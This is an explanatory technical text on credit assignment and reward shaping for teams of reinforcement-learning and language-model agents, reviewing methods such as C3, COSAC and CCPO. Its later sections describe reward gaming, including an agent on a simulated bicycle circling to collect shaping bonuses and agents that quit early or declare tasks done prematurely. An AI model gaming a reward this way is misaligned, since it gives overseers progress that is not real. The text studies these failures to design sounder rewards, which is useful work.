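A critic can predict returns well and still get credit wrong, because returns vary much more than the effect of one action. A large fire greatly lowers the team's return whatever one crew does next. In FLARE, the critics' typical error in predicting the return was roughly 80 to 160 times the typical size of the replayed credit. An error that hardly affects R² can therefore be much larger than the difference between two actions.

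A learned critic's predictions are also guesses for actions that don't appear in the records. Suppose Alice's policy gives waiting a 10% chance at some moment, but she fetched the dish in every recorded run. If we raise the critic's prediction for waiting by 0.5, the critic still fits the records equally well, but the average over her policy rises by 0.05, so the credit for fetching the dish falls by 0.05. We can't tell from the records which prediction is right. A neural network fills such gaps by generalising from other moments, which may or may not work.

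If a critic inflated all credit by the same factor, training would not suffer, because the algorithm rescales the scores. Whether the critic ranks the actions in the right order matters more, and FLARE leaves this unresolved. Moghaddasi ran 256 replays per action for one critic, but the replayed credit was still too noisy to rank the actions. Each critic ranked the 20 actions almost identically for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft, as untrained critics also did. This is some indirect evidence of a problem, because the same command has different effects for each type of agent.

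### Restoring a conversation

Replay can be simpler in a team of language models because the agents often communicate only in text. If the log contains everything an agent receives as input (the task, earlier messages and fixed instructions), restoring the log restores everything that affects what happens next. Chen and colleagues' C3 relies on this when it replaces one message and continues the run.

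They also explain when replay fails. The log has to include tool results, stored memories and decisions about who speaks next. If a random influence is missing from the log, the developer can draw it again, which adds noise but no systematic error. But if an agent has changed a database or something else in the outside world, restoring the text doesn't undo the change, and the comparison may be wrong. In the kitchen example, the developer has to save both the messages and the state of the kitchen, because restoring Bob's messages doesn't put the pumpkin back on the counter.

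At each message, C3 samples $n$ alternatives from the same agent and continues each of them $c$ times to the final reward. It doesn't share random draws between the alternatives. A message's credit is its average reward minus the average reward of the other alternatives. For a given set of alternatives, the variance of this credit is

$$\frac{\sigma^2\, n}{c\,(n-1)}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the reward from one continuation. With four alternatives, four continuations of each, and a success rate of one half, the standard error is about 0.29. That is too large for judging a single message, and reducing it to 0.05 would take more than 130 continuations of each alternative.

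Chen and colleagues compared C3 with a critic on a team of two small models solving mathematics problems, in which the Reasoner wrote a plan and the Actor wrote the solution. To get a reference ranking of the alternatives, they continued each one another 16 times. C3's ranking, based on four continuations of each alternative, correlated at 0.69 with the reference. That is close to the highest correlation to be expected, since two such references correlated at only 0.73 with each other. The critic, trained on the same runs, reached 0.29, and giving it four times as many runs did not bring it up to C3's level. The critic was therefore poor at ordering the alternatives in this task, which the FLARE results could not show either way.

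Better credit also improved training. With answers limited to 512 tokens, the team trained with C3 solved 82.8% of the problems in MATH500, a standard test, compared with 74.5% for a team trained on a shared score and 69.3% for one trained with a critic. Part of this gain may come from learning to be brief, because the untrained team already solved 88.5% with a limit of 2,048 tokens. Training under the longer limit raised that only to 89.5% with C3 and 88.9% with the critic.

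C3 used 37% fewer training tokens than the critic method in the longer setting because it reuses the beginning of each run. Generating two plans and four solutions for each plan takes ten messages in total, whereas eight separate runs take sixteen.

The scores become less reliable in longer chains. Chen and colleagues split the continuations of the first message in half and checked whether both halves ranked the alternatives alike. The correlation was 0.64 with two agents, 0.15 with five and 0.01 with ten, mainly because the first message affected the result less in longer chains. In the chain of ten, the first agent only restates the problem, so it makes little difference which of its messages is used.

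The same approach works for an agent that picks from a short menu. *ASCT* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained a single agent to answer questions by choosing how to search for passages, how many to keep, and whether to search again. At each choice, a separate search procedure restores the situation and runs 12 workflows to the end, trying every available option at least once. An option's value is the average final utility of the workflows that begin with it, where utility is answer quality minus a penalty for the work done. The chosen option's credit is its value minus the average option value under the agent's policy.

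Over three seeds, agents trained with ASCT reached a utility of 0.619, against 0.594 for VinePPO, which estimates the value before and after each choice, and 0.565 for training on the final result alone. ASCT needed about half as many extra tokens as VinePPO. VinePPO has the agent make the later choices in each trial, whereas ASCT uses simple search rules. ASCT's credit therefore measures how good an option is when the search rules finish the job, which may differ from how good it is when the agent does.

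The extra trials still use many tokens. Li and colleagues subtract 0.0001 units of utility per token, and at that rate the agent has to answer about 360,000 questions before the improvement over training on the final result outweighs the tokens used in the extra trials.

### Predicting the reward of imagined runs

When the reward comes from a slow test, a robot or a human judge, scoring can take more time or effort than generating text, so the developer will want to avoid scoring every alternative. *COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for teams whose agents each produce one output in a fixed order. The method continues the runs but predicts their rewards instead of measuring them.

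The team first does a batch of ordinary runs, and a regression fits the reward as a sum of one term per agent:

$$\hat f(a) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \hat\varphi_k(a_k)$$

Here $a_k$ is the output of agent $k$, and $\hat\varphi_k(a_k)$ is the estimated effect of that output on the reward. To score agent $k$, COSAC generates several continuations from its actual output and several from just before it acted, then uses the fitted formula to predict the reward of each. The credit is the average prediction for the first group minus the average for the second, so it is an increment in which predicted reward measures progress. It includes the agent's influence on later agents because they can respond to its output in the continuations.

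The sum is a poor model when actions are useful only in combination. Suppose the batch is split equally among the four combinations of having or lacking sliced pumpkin and having or lacking a dish, and only the runs with both earn a reward of 1. The best-fitting sum then gives the dish an effect of 0.5 in every run, although its effect is 1 with slices and 0 without them. Adding terms for pairs of outputs fixes this example. In a two-agent game where the reward depended on the combination of choices, pair terms raised the R² of the fitted reward from 0.18 to 0.64. But the number of such terms grows quickly with the size of the team.

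In simulated games with known true credits, COSAC's credit estimates for a team of 16 had about half the error of C3's and a thirtieth of the shared reward's. It also learned best in teams of four or more when every method had the same number of reward evaluations. With two agents, the shared reward did slightly better.

C3 came last in those learning tests, even behind the shared reward, although it did well in Chen and colleagues' experiments. Limits on reward evaluations explain much of the difference. In the games, C3 used many of its evaluations on alternatives, which left fewer for updating the agents. Chen and colleagues had only two agents, so they could use the same eight evaluations to score both the plans and the solutions. Dividing eight evaluations evenly among a chain of five agents leaves too few to test two alternatives per message, so C3 can't make a comparison.

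The results with language models are less clear. Deshmukh and colleagues trained a planner, an implementer, a reviewer and a finaliser on ten small programming tasks. During training, the average shortfall from a perfect score was 61% smaller with COSAC than with the shared reward, but a single task accounted for 81% of the gain. Without that task, the shortfall was 24% smaller, and COSAC did better on four tasks, worse on four and the same on one or two. In most cases, the final teams trained with the two methods did equally well.

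A regression needs repeated categories, but no two free-text messages are the same, so COSAC sorts messages into bins by similarity for the programming tasks. Two messages in the same bin get the same estimated effect, even if one contains a bug and the other doesn't.

### What goes wrong with removal

Removing an agent is simpler than replacing an action, because the developer doesn't have to choose an alternative. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* does this with CCPO, a method for a team in which a Thinker writes out some reasoning and a Solver gives the answer. The Solver also answers the question without seeing the Thinker's reasoning. The Thinker's credit is the team's reward minus the Solver's reward alone:

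$$\Delta = R_{\text{team}} - R_{\text{solo}}$$

The result from one run can be misleading. If the Thinker raises the Solver's chance of success from 0.6 to 0.8, and a right answer is worth 1, its average credit is 0.2. But if the attempts with and without help are independent, the Solver will fail with help and succeed without it in 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% of runs. In those runs the Thinker gets −1, despite being useful on average.

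With the training algorithm GRPO, CCPO beat the shared reward on MATH500 for all four models tested, by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points. Results on other tests varied. On AMC23, which has only 40 questions, one model scored 15 points higher with CCPO than with the shared reward, and another scored 12.5 points, or five questions, lower. CCPO also used extra reward evaluations, so the two methods were not compared at equal compute.

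The Solver can't be scored the same way, because without it there is no answer. CCPO instead gives the Solver a mixture of the team's reward and the Solver's own solo reward. Teams with an orchestrator, an agent that assigns the work and combines the results, have the same problem. Some developers assign a score of 0 when removing an agent leaves the team unable to function, but Lu and colleagues warn that this confuses an agent's contribution with its veto power.

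Even if the system keeps running after a removal, the other agents have to work with unfamiliar inputs. Chen and colleagues prove a version of this for agents that read each other's messages word for word. If an agent never normally sends an empty message, removing its message gives its readers inputs they would never otherwise see. The change in reward therefore includes the readers' reaction to the gap, and running more trials doesn't remove this effect. The effect shifts the credit of every message the agent might have sent at that point by the same amount, so their order doesn't change. But the shift may differ between agents, which makes comparisons between them unreliable.

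Baba, Kishikawa and Kodera (2026), in *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation*, encountered what may be the same problem. In their system, three agents write drafts about the left, right and central regions of a chest X-ray, and a fourth combines them into a report. To compute removal-based credit, the fourth agent writes the report again without one of the drafts, and the agent that wrote the omitted draft gets the difference in reward.

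Training on this credit worked worse than giving all four agents the same reward. On the main dataset, the score for the accuracy of common findings was 0.518 instead of 0.556, and the score for findings and the relations between them was 0.292 instead of 0.316. Both scores were also lower on a second dataset. Baba and colleagues suggest that the difference in reward partly measured how well the fourth agent could cope with a missing draft. For example, if a patient's lungs are healthy, the fourth agent might correctly write that both are clear without having seen the left-hand draft, so an accurate draft would receive no credit.

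The experiment doesn't rule out other explanations. Removal-based credit is also the difference between two noisy rewards, and a shared reward may be good enough when four agents each write once. But the result shows that giving each agent its own credit can make training worse.

One remedy is to replace the missing message with another from the same agent, as C3 does, so that the agent reading it gets the kind of input it usually gets. However, the comparison then measures how good the original message was relative to the agent's usual messages, not whether the team needs the agent.

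Another shortcut is to have a language model predict what would have happened without the agent. Lu and colleagues tested such predictions against real removals in PlanCraft, a set of planning tasks based on the game Minecraft. The predictions were wrong in 30% to 52% of cases, usually because the model predicted success when the reduced team failed. They used less than a fifth as many tokens as real removals. Using a more capable model did not make them more accurate.

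Removal is still the right comparison when a developer is considering removing an agent. In the office tasks of WorkBench, Lu and colleagues dropped the agent whose removal had looked most beneficial in earlier trials. The success rate rose by 3.5 percentage points and token use fell by 26.5%. In a medical team, deleting three agents lowered the ethical reasoning score by 4.6 points, while giving three agents a different language model raised it by 4 points without reducing diagnostic accuracy.

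### Choosing a method

The choice depends on what the developer can restore, what is expensive, and whether the score is for an action or an agent.

| Setting | Method | What it scores | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A simulator that can save its state, with immediate effects | One-step replay with shared random events, as in FLARE | A single action | Misses delayed effects |
| A simulator that can save its state, with delayed effects | Replay to the end with shared random events | A single action | Expensive and noisy |
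| A short chain of language models with a complete log | Replace a message and continue, as in C3 | A single message | Less reliable for early messages in long chains |
| One agent with a short menu of options | Search from restored moments, as in ASCT | A single action | Depends on who makes the later choices |
| Agents that each act once in a fixed order, with an expensive reward | Fitted reward with imagined continuations, as in COSAC | An agent's one output | Can miss interactions between agents |
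| A decision about whether to keep an agent | Removal and a new run, as in CCPO | A whole agent | Fails for necessary agents and gives the others unfamiliar inputs |
| A task that nobody can restore or rerun | A learned critic or a language-model judge | A single action | May be wrong without any visible sign |

If replays are possible but take too much compute to use throughout, a developer can rely on a critic and check it against some replays. The check should compare the critic's credit for each action with the credit computed by replay, as in FLARE, because predicting the team's return well is little evidence that a critic scores individual actions correctly. It should also include moments when the choice of action makes no difference, where a sound critic would give every action the same value.

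A developer can also save replays by first using a cheaper measure, such as ITES, to pick out the doubtful actions.

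## Telling redundant and premature steps from useful ones

ITES can find doubtful actions with little effort, but a low score doesn't show what was wrong with the action. Alice scores zero or less when she fetches a pumpkin nobody needs, when she gets a command wrong, and when she brings a dish before it is due on her list. The first action is wasted, the second needs correcting, and the third may be fine. A developer has to find out which of these happened before removing or penalising an action.

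### A sorting procedure

The checks below sort low-scoring actions into five kinds. They require the log, a reference sequence, and either a simulator or a list of what each action needs and changes. An action gets the first label that fits. The check for useful effects comes early so that a useful action isn't labeled as a repeat or as badly timed.

1. Compare the action with what the agent meant to do. The cooks in Collab-Overcooked write a short analysis before each plan, so their intentions are in the log. If the command has a wrong argument, such as a misnamed dispenser, or its result isn't what the agent intended, the action was *wrongly executed*.

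2. Follow whatever the action produced, moved or reported to its next use, and continue towards the final result. If the chain gets there, delete the action, along with any later action that can't run without it. If the task now fails, the action was *enabling*.

3. Look for an earlier action with the same effect. If there is one, and nothing has happened since to undo that effect, the action was *repeated*.

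4. Check whether the task needs the action later, and whether a step it depends on is still missing. If both are true, the action was *premature*. Asking Alice to cut before there is anything on the chopping board is an example.

5. If no other label fits, the action was *irrelevant*.

The second check needs the deletion because tracing effects alone can make a mistake look useful. In the tofu example, Alice cuts the tofu, picks up an egg that the dish doesn't need, and puts it on the counter. Both egg actions score below zero. Suppose she then picks up the chopped tofu and delivers it to the counter. A cook can hold only one item, so she had to put the egg down before picking up the tofu, and she had to pick the egg up before she could put it down. The chain of effects leading to the delivery therefore includes both egg actions.

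We can tell irrelevant actions from enabling ones by deleting each action and checking what still happens. If we delete Alice's picking up the egg, she can't put it down either, so both actions disappear and the tofu still reaches the counter. If we delete only the putting down, her hands stay full and the tofu stays on the board. Picking up the egg was therefore irrelevant, and putting it down was enabling despite its score of −0.063.

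*Improving Plan Execution Flexibility using Block-Substitution* (2024) traces both tests, long used in automated planning, to work by Fink and Yang in 1992. An action is *backward justified* if it supplies a fact that the goal, or another backward justified action, needs. It is *greedily justified* if removing it and everything that depends on it makes the plan fail. A plan is *perfectly justified* if removing any group of its actions would break it. This standard is stricter because it may be possible to remove two actions together but neither alone.

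The third check needs more evidence than a repeated command. If Bob loses the clean dish, for example, Alice has to use the same command to fetch another. *ET-Agent* (2026) treats a tool call as redundant if the agent already has enough information, or if the call closely repeats an earlier one and seeks nothing new. *The Cognitive Bandwidth Bottleneck* (2025) defines repetitive actions more narrowly, requiring that they also follow negative feedback from the environment. One of its examples is reopening a drawer that the agent has already found empty.

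The type of redundant action can also suggest how to fix the agent. *LAMB* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides redundant actions in the household tasks of ALFWorld into five types, including looking again at something already seen and retrying an action that had failed. Such retries made up 20% of all actions by PABU, an agent that keeps a written summary of its progress. The LAMB agent, which stores its memory as numerical vectors, made none. Ding and colleagues suggest that written summaries tend to record that the agent tried something but omit whether it failed, or why. If that is right, the agent needs a better memory, because a penalty for repeating would not fix the cause.

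### Requests for the wrong step

Sun and colleagues used three similar categories in an experiment on requests. They took five actions that Alice performs for a soup at the third level of difficulty: picking up the ingredient, putting it in a utensil, cutting or stirring it, picking up the result, and placing it on the counter. For each action, they chose five moments from recorded runs at which Bob should have requested it. They then gave each model the same kitchen state and memories 20 times per moment, for 500 trials per model.

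A request passed if its ITES was above zero. The researchers sorted the failures by hand, calling a request premature if it belonged later in the task, repetitive if it belonged earlier, and irrelevant if the task never called for it.

All four models that Sun and colleagues tested did well on the first action and worse on later ones. In their breakdown of errors for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, premature and repetitive requests both became more common as the task went on, especially with Llama, the smaller model. They conclude that the models struggle to track which step the task has reached.

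Part of this increase comes from the test's design, because Bob has no earlier request to repeat at the first action. But that can't explain the premature requests, since the number of later actions Bob could wrongly ask for shrinks as the task goes on.

Sun and colleagues ran two follow-up tests to find the cause. Rewriting the recipe with one line per action improved the scores, but they still declined as the task went on. Moving the line for the required action to the top of the recipe removed most of the decline. Sun and colleagues attribute the decline to a bias towards early items and to poor tracking over long chains of actions. A model that requested whatever came first in the recipe would produce the same result, so the improvement doesn't show that the models kept better track of the kitchen.

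Similar errors appear in larger teams. In *AgentWorld*, Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had teams of 3 to 20 agents work together in an online role-playing game. They classified 61 faulty messages from teams running Gemini 3 Flash. In 23 of them, an agent repeated known information or referred to finished work, for example by asking about sticks for a magic staff that a teammate had already made. In another seven, an agent declared the task complete too early. Shu and colleagues suspect that agents send the stale messages because they misjudge what their teammates are doing.

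### An early dish that looks like a mistake

Sorting actions by their position in a list works only if the list allows for every good order. In the earlier pumpkin soup run where Alice brings the clean dish before she touches the pumpkin, her two dish actions score 0 and her TES ends at 5/7, as if she had wasted two actions and left two undone.

Under the second check, however, Alice's trip was enabling. Bob takes the dish from the counter, fills it and delivers it, and if we delete her trip, he has nothing to serve the soup in. The trip wasn't premature either, because fetching a clean dish doesn't depend on any other step. The reference sequence puts the dish last only so that the slices reach Bob sooner, and the time limit should leave room for a short delay.

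Whether fetching the dish early is harmless depends on counter space. The kitchens in the transcripts that Sun and colleagues published have three counter spaces, so the dish can occupy one while the slices go on another. With only one space, the dish would block the slices. Bob could pick up the dish, but then his hands would be full when the slices arrived, and he would have nowhere to put it down. Fetching the dish would then be premature, because Bob would need to have collected the slices first. Alice's two dish actions would still score 0, the same as when they were harmless.

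### Tracing back from success

Following effects by hand takes too long in a run with hundreds of actions. Shu and colleagues have a language model do it, working backwards from the result. In their game, each agent takes one action per round and learns about its teammates' plans only through chat messages, which also count as actions. The method works as follows:

1. Show the model, GPT-4.1, the objective and every action in the run, and ask which final actions achieved the objective directly. These form the initial *contributing set*.
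2. Starting with the last round, ask which of the round's actions enabled any later action already in the set, and add them to it.
3. Repeat for each earlier round until reaching the first.
4. Divide the size of the contributing set $\mathcal{C}$ by the total number of actions $\mathcal{T}$ in the run.

The result is the *Causal Collaboration Effectiveness* (CCE):

$$\mathrm{CCE} = \frac{|\mathcal{C}|}{|\mathcal{T}|}$$

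The same fraction for one agent's actions shows how much of that agent's effort contributed.

In one example, a lumberjack, a woodworker and a wizard have to make a magic staff. One log makes four sticks, and the staff takes five sticks and a bead, which the wizard already has. The method traces back from the action that made the staff to the sticks and then to the logs, which the lumberjack handed to the woodworker in round 2 and to the wizard in round 4. Of the 27 actions in the run, 12 are in the contributing set, so the CCE is 0.444. A single milestone for the finished staff would have credited only the action that made it. In the soup case, the same method would credit Alice's early dish, because Bob used it.

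Shu and colleagues tested four models released in 2025 on 100 tasks written by people. The best overall score was 0.320:

| Model | Tasks completed | CCE, all runs | CCE, successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52% | 0.320 | 0.609 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45% | 0.294 | 0.653 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 36% | 0.206 | 0.571 |
| DeepSeek R1-70B | 20% | 0.125 | not reported |

The paper concludes that less than a third of even the best model's actions contributed to success. But a failed run scores 0 by definition, whatever the agents did in it, so the overall score is the success rate multiplied by the average score for successful runs. When Gemini's teams succeeded, about 61% of their actions contributed. DeepSeek's figures imply about 62.5%, which would rank it second on successful runs. The overall ranking therefore mostly reflects how often each model succeeds. Comparing only successful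 runs is also flawed, because the models succeeded on different tasks.

Scoring failed runs as zero also makes the method least useful when a developer most needs a diagnosis. If the miners dig up all the ore and the smith then forges the wrong item, there is no final success to trace back from. A developer could instead trace back from the last subgoals the team reached, which the benchmark's checking programs often record.

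A human annotator agreed with GPT-4.1 on 69 of 84 judgements, or 82%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with GPT-4.1 about as well, with a kappa of 0.66 over 7,298 judgements, and the four agent models ranked in the same order with each of three judges. The method is therefore reasonable for comparing models over many runs but less dependable for a single run. At 82% agreement, a person would dispute about five of the 27 judgements in the staff example.

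The annotator also followed the same instructions as the judge, so their agreement doesn't show that the instructions were right. The instructions deliberately counted any action that helped even slightly as contributing, so Shu and colleagues describe the score as an upper bound on useful effort. Alice's egg could count, since the prompt includes prerequisite steps and doesn't have the judge check whether the task would have succeeded without them. The judge could also miss some contributions. Agents act one after another within a round, but the published prompt has the judge check only whether an action enabled something in a later round, so help that a teammate used in the same round could go uncounted.

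### Verification, backups, exploration and backtracking

Tracing and deletion score an action by what happened afterwards, so they undervalue precautions that turn out not to be needed. Suppose Bob loses the clean dish in one run out of ten, too late for anyone to fetch another. If Alice always leaves a spare on the counter, the team's chance of success rises by up to 0.1. In the other nine runs, nobody touches the spare, so tracing and deletion class it as waste. Replaying one of those runs with the same random events also gives the spare a value of 0. To measure its value, a developer has to replay the run many times from the moment Alice leaves the spare, with new random events, so that Bob sometimes loses the dish.

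Fetching the spare can also make the soup late. The spare is still worth having if this happens in one run out of twenty, but not if it happens in one run out of five.

Verification has the same problem when it finds nothing wrong. *TraceLite* (2026) describes a coding agent that viewed its changes to a program, ran a validation step, and viewed the changes again. The validation altered no files, so both views were identical. A score based only on file changes would rate both the validation and the second view as useless. But the validation could have exposed a fault, while the second view could have shown something new only if the validation had changed the files. In the runs that *TraceLite* examined, 41.75% of the observations overlapped with another in the same run. This figure measures repeated text, so it is useful for shortening an agent's input, but it is not the share of actions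 that were wasted.

Leaving out a check can be an error. For *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) had people label 8,509 steps from 1,000 runs by agents that use tools such as web search. A step got +1 if it helped, 0 if it was neutral or exploratory, and −1 if it was wrong or harmful. One of their examples of a mistake is a run in which the agent accepted a user's claim without using a tool to verify it. Because the agent never made the check, no score for individual actions could have flagged the check as redundant or premature.

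Exploration is easier to judge fairly if we consider only what the agent knew at the time. Ding and colleagues call an action redundant if, given the agent's past observations and the rules of the environment, it neither advances an unfinished subgoal nor resolves an uncertainty that matters to the task. Opening a drawer for the first time need not be redundant, even if the drawer is empty, but opening it again is redundant if the agent has no reason to think its contents have changed.

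Even with a fair definition, less redundancy doesn't necessarily mean better work. In ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, 4.66% of PABU's actions were redundant, compared with 9.45% of LAMB's. But PABU completed only 61.5% of the tasks, while LAMB completed 83.5%. Ding and colleagues explain that PABU tended to stop early on complex tasks, before redundant actions could build up. Fan and colleagues similarly found that a small Qwen model completed the fewest tasks of the five models they sampled, but had a relatively high share of correct steps because it gave up early on hard tasks. Rewarding a low rate of redundant actions could therefore train agents to quit early.

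The argument for penalties is that precautions take time, and an agent that isn't penalized for checking has little reason to stop. GPT-5 Mini sent the most messages of the four models in the role-playing game, about 44 per task, but came third in success. In failed runs it spent 26% of its actions on chat. This doesn't prove that the messages caused the failures, since a team in trouble has more to discuss.

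Too little checking may hurt as well. When Shu and colleagues also ran teams of Gemini agents that couldn't send messages, the teams completed 22.9% of tasks without a shared plan and 17.6% with one written by people. The suggested explanation is that the agents committed to their assignments but couldn't check on their teammates or repair the plan when it failed. The evidence is weak because the percentages match eight successes out of 35 and six out of 34.

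Backtracking can lower the progress measure even when the work being undone was wrong. Li, Zhu and Narechania (2026), in *Alignment-Process-Outcome*, argue that measures of process may count productive exploration as inefficiency, and that a team that agrees easily may settle too early on a mediocre solution. They want teams to record abandoned routes and reuse what they learned from them. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. Its argument is stronger for open-ended work such as design than for following a fixed recipe, where abandoning a correct route halfway usually wastes time.

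When a step is plainly a mistake, the penalty should fall on that step and not on the one that repairs it. Yang and colleagues criticise a labelling method, designed for a single model's reasoning, that marks every step after the first error as invalid. In a team, this would penalise an agent that tries to fix the error. They propose judging each later message by whether it steers the team back towards success, but they haven't tested the idea. Fan and colleagues compromise by giving −1 to an error and to the steps that depend on it, until the agent corrects the error or moves on to something unrelated. The correction gets +1, which only cancels the −1 for the error, so an agent can't profit from making mistakes in order to fix them.

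Automatic judges don't yet apply such distinctions reliably. The best of the 20 models that Fan and colleagues tested matched the human labels on 81.6% of steps. The models they examined closely did worst on neutral steps, often labelling them helpful. One reason is that the value of an exploratory step may become clear only later, when the agent does or doesn't use what it found.

Another judge seems to have been too harsh. Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, used Claude Sonnet 4 to look for redundant and superfluous steps in the runs of a research system. The model found 93% of the efficiency errors that people had marked, and 76% of the errors it flagged were among those marked. But its ratings of each run's efficiency, on a three-level scale, matched a human's only 35.6% of the time. Jia and colleagues suspect that it also lowered the ratings for errors unrelated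 to efficiency.

For training, a small fixed penalty for every action is safer than a penalty based on these labels. A check can then make up for its penalty only by improving the team's results. Heavier penalties are easiest to defend when an agent retries a failed action and nothing has changed, because it already has evidence that the action won't work. Penalties for checks should be lightest just before an action that nobody can undo, such as sending an email or delivering the dish.

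## When increments of progress add up to utility

Rewards for progress and penalties for wasted steps help only if a team that scores better on them also produces better outcomes. The simplest case to check is the total for a whole run. If $P_t$ is the progress measure after $t$ actions and the run has $T$ actions, then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} (P_t - P_{t-1}) = P_T - P_0$$

When each action's score is the change in progress it produces, the scores add up to final progress minus starting progress, because the values in between cancel (a *telescoping sum*). A team that loses progress and regains it therefore gets the same total as a team that never lost it. If all runs start from the same point, their totals rank them by final progress. This ranking matches a ranking by utility only if higher final progress always means higher utility.

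### What the total measures

When progress is measured as the estimated probability of success, and a success is worth 1 and a failure 0, the probability at the end of a run equals the utility. The increments then add up to the utility minus the initial estimate, provided the last estimate is the actual result. Poor estimates along the way give credit to the wrong actions but don't change the total.

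A share of milestones does worse, because a failed run that finished three of the four recipe steps still gets 0.75.

ITES starts from an empty history with a TES of 0, so one cook's scores add up to that cook's final TES. Sun and colleagues call the average of the two cooks' totals *Progress Completeness*. It measures how closely and efficiently the cooks followed their lists, but doesn't account for the value of the dish. A failed run can therefore get a higher total than a successful one. Suppose Bob performs the first eight of his nine pumpkin soup actions perfectly but never delivers. His scores add up to 0.938. If he instead takes five useless actions along the way but delivers in time, they add up to 0.791.

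Ranking single runs correctly is still not enough when chance plays a part, because a developer then compares averages. Suppose a late soup is worth a little, and a progress measure puts the three possible outcomes in the right order:

| Outcome | Final progress | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| soup on time | 1 | 1 |
| soup late | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| no soup | 0 | 0 |

A careful plan always delivers late, so it averages 0.8 for progress and 0.2 for utility. A fast plan delivers on time in half of all runs and otherwise ruins the soup, so it averages 0.5 for both. Ranking by average progress therefore puts the careful plan first, even though the fast plan has higher average utility. Average progress ranks every pair of plans correctly only if utility is a straight-line function of final progress, $U = aP_T + b$ with $a > 0$.

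### Progress that an agent can earn twice

The telescoping sum also assumes that a loss counts as much as the gain before it. Discounting breaks this, because the loss comes later. Suppose progress counts clean dishes on the counter, and Alice puts a dish down and picks it up again at the next timestep. With a discount of 0.9, three ways of paying for progress give her:

| Rule | Putting it down | Picking it up, discounted | One loop |
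|---|---|---|---|
| new progress minus old | +1 | −0.9 | 0.1 |
| gains only | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 × new progress minus old | +0.9 | −0.9 | 0 |

With plain increments, the loop yields slightly more reward than standing idle, but less than leaving the dish on the counter. Rewarding only gains is far worse. Each loop takes two timesteps, so discounting makes it worth 0.81 times the one before, and looping forever yields $1/(1-0.81) \approx 5.3$, compared with 1 for putting the dish down and leaving it there. Milestones that can lapse and be regained have the same problem if the developer rewards only their completion.

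In a 1998 report, Randløv and Alstrøm describe rewarding an agent on a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal without punishing it for driving away. The agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Klassen (2016) quotes the report in lecture slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations* and illustrates the problem with a numerical example. Each move gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and each move towards the goal adds a bonus of 3. Going forward and back then gives 2 − 1 = 1, so an agent that repeats this for long enough accumulates more than the 100 for reaching the goal. If each move away also subtracts 3, going forward and back gives 2 − 4 = −2, the same as without any bonus.

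Keeping the highest value so far, as AgentBoard does, also stops repeated payments, but it hides lost progress.

### Adding progress to the true reward

The third rule in the table is the one that Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved safe for a single agent. Their setting is a Markov decision process, a task in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of what happens next. Let $\Phi$, the *potential*, be any function of the state, such as a progress measure. The developer adds to the true reward a *shaping reward*

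$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $s$ is the old state, $s'$ is the new one, and $\gamma$ is the discount used in training. The theorem states that every policy that is best with the added reward is also best without it, and vice versa. The potential can be badly wrong without changing this. The paper also proves a converse: any other kind of added reward, apart from rescaling the original, can make a worse policy look best in some environment.

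The reason is a telescoping sum with a discount. Over a run of $T$ steps,

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\,\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is zero at the end, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The starting state is fixed before the agent acts, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same.

The same equation explains why a developer can't drop the true reward and train on the shaping reward alone. Every policy would earn $-\Phi(s_0)$, whether the cooks deliver the soup, burn it or stand idle. Adding the shaping reward to the true reward is safe because it changes every policy's total by this same amount.

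Shaping can still speed up learning, because it changes when the agent receives feedback. Alice gets a positive number when she cuts the pumpkin, without waiting for Bob to deliver. For simple methods that keep a table of estimated values, shaping has the same effect as filling in the table with $\Phi$ before training starts. These initial guesses are then corrected through experience. A method that gives every action the score of the whole run gains nothing from shaping. For example, if GRPO runs the same task ten times, shaping adds the same constant to all ten scores, and subtracting the group's average removes it.

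The most helpful potential is the value of a state under perfect play, because each mistake then costs the agent something at once. Nobody knows that value in advance, but a developer can estimate it from milestones. In one of the 1999 experiments that Klassen describes, an agent had to collect four flags in order and then reach a goal, at a cost of 1 per step. The potential was

$$\Phi(s) = -\frac{4.5 - n}{5}\,t$$

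where $n$ is the number of flags collected and $t$ is an estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal. This turns a count of subgoals into a rough forecast of the cost still to come.

The theorem allows single steps of a loop to carry positive shaping rewards, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns. The loop's total can also differ from zero, unless it starts from a potential of zero. If an agent goes from a potential of 5 to 6 and back, with a discount of 0.9, it earns 0.4 and then −1.5, which comes to −0.95 after discounting. But the loop also delays the rest of the run, whose shaping rewards total −5, and the delay discounts them to −4.05. The total is −5 with or without the loop. Shaping rewards are therefore harmless in training, but they will mislead a developer who uses them to judge single actions.

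The theorem is about potentials that depend on the current state, but TES depends on a cook's history. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends the proof to potentials that depend on the history of states, and the same cancellation works for a history of actions. With no discount, the shaping reward for each action is its ITES, and the final TES is deducted when the run ends. This removes the incentive to exploit gaps in the list. When Alice has taken an unlisted route, fetching a needless second dish still earns her 0.167 immediately, but the final deduction cancels this reward.

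### Clearing the account when a run ends

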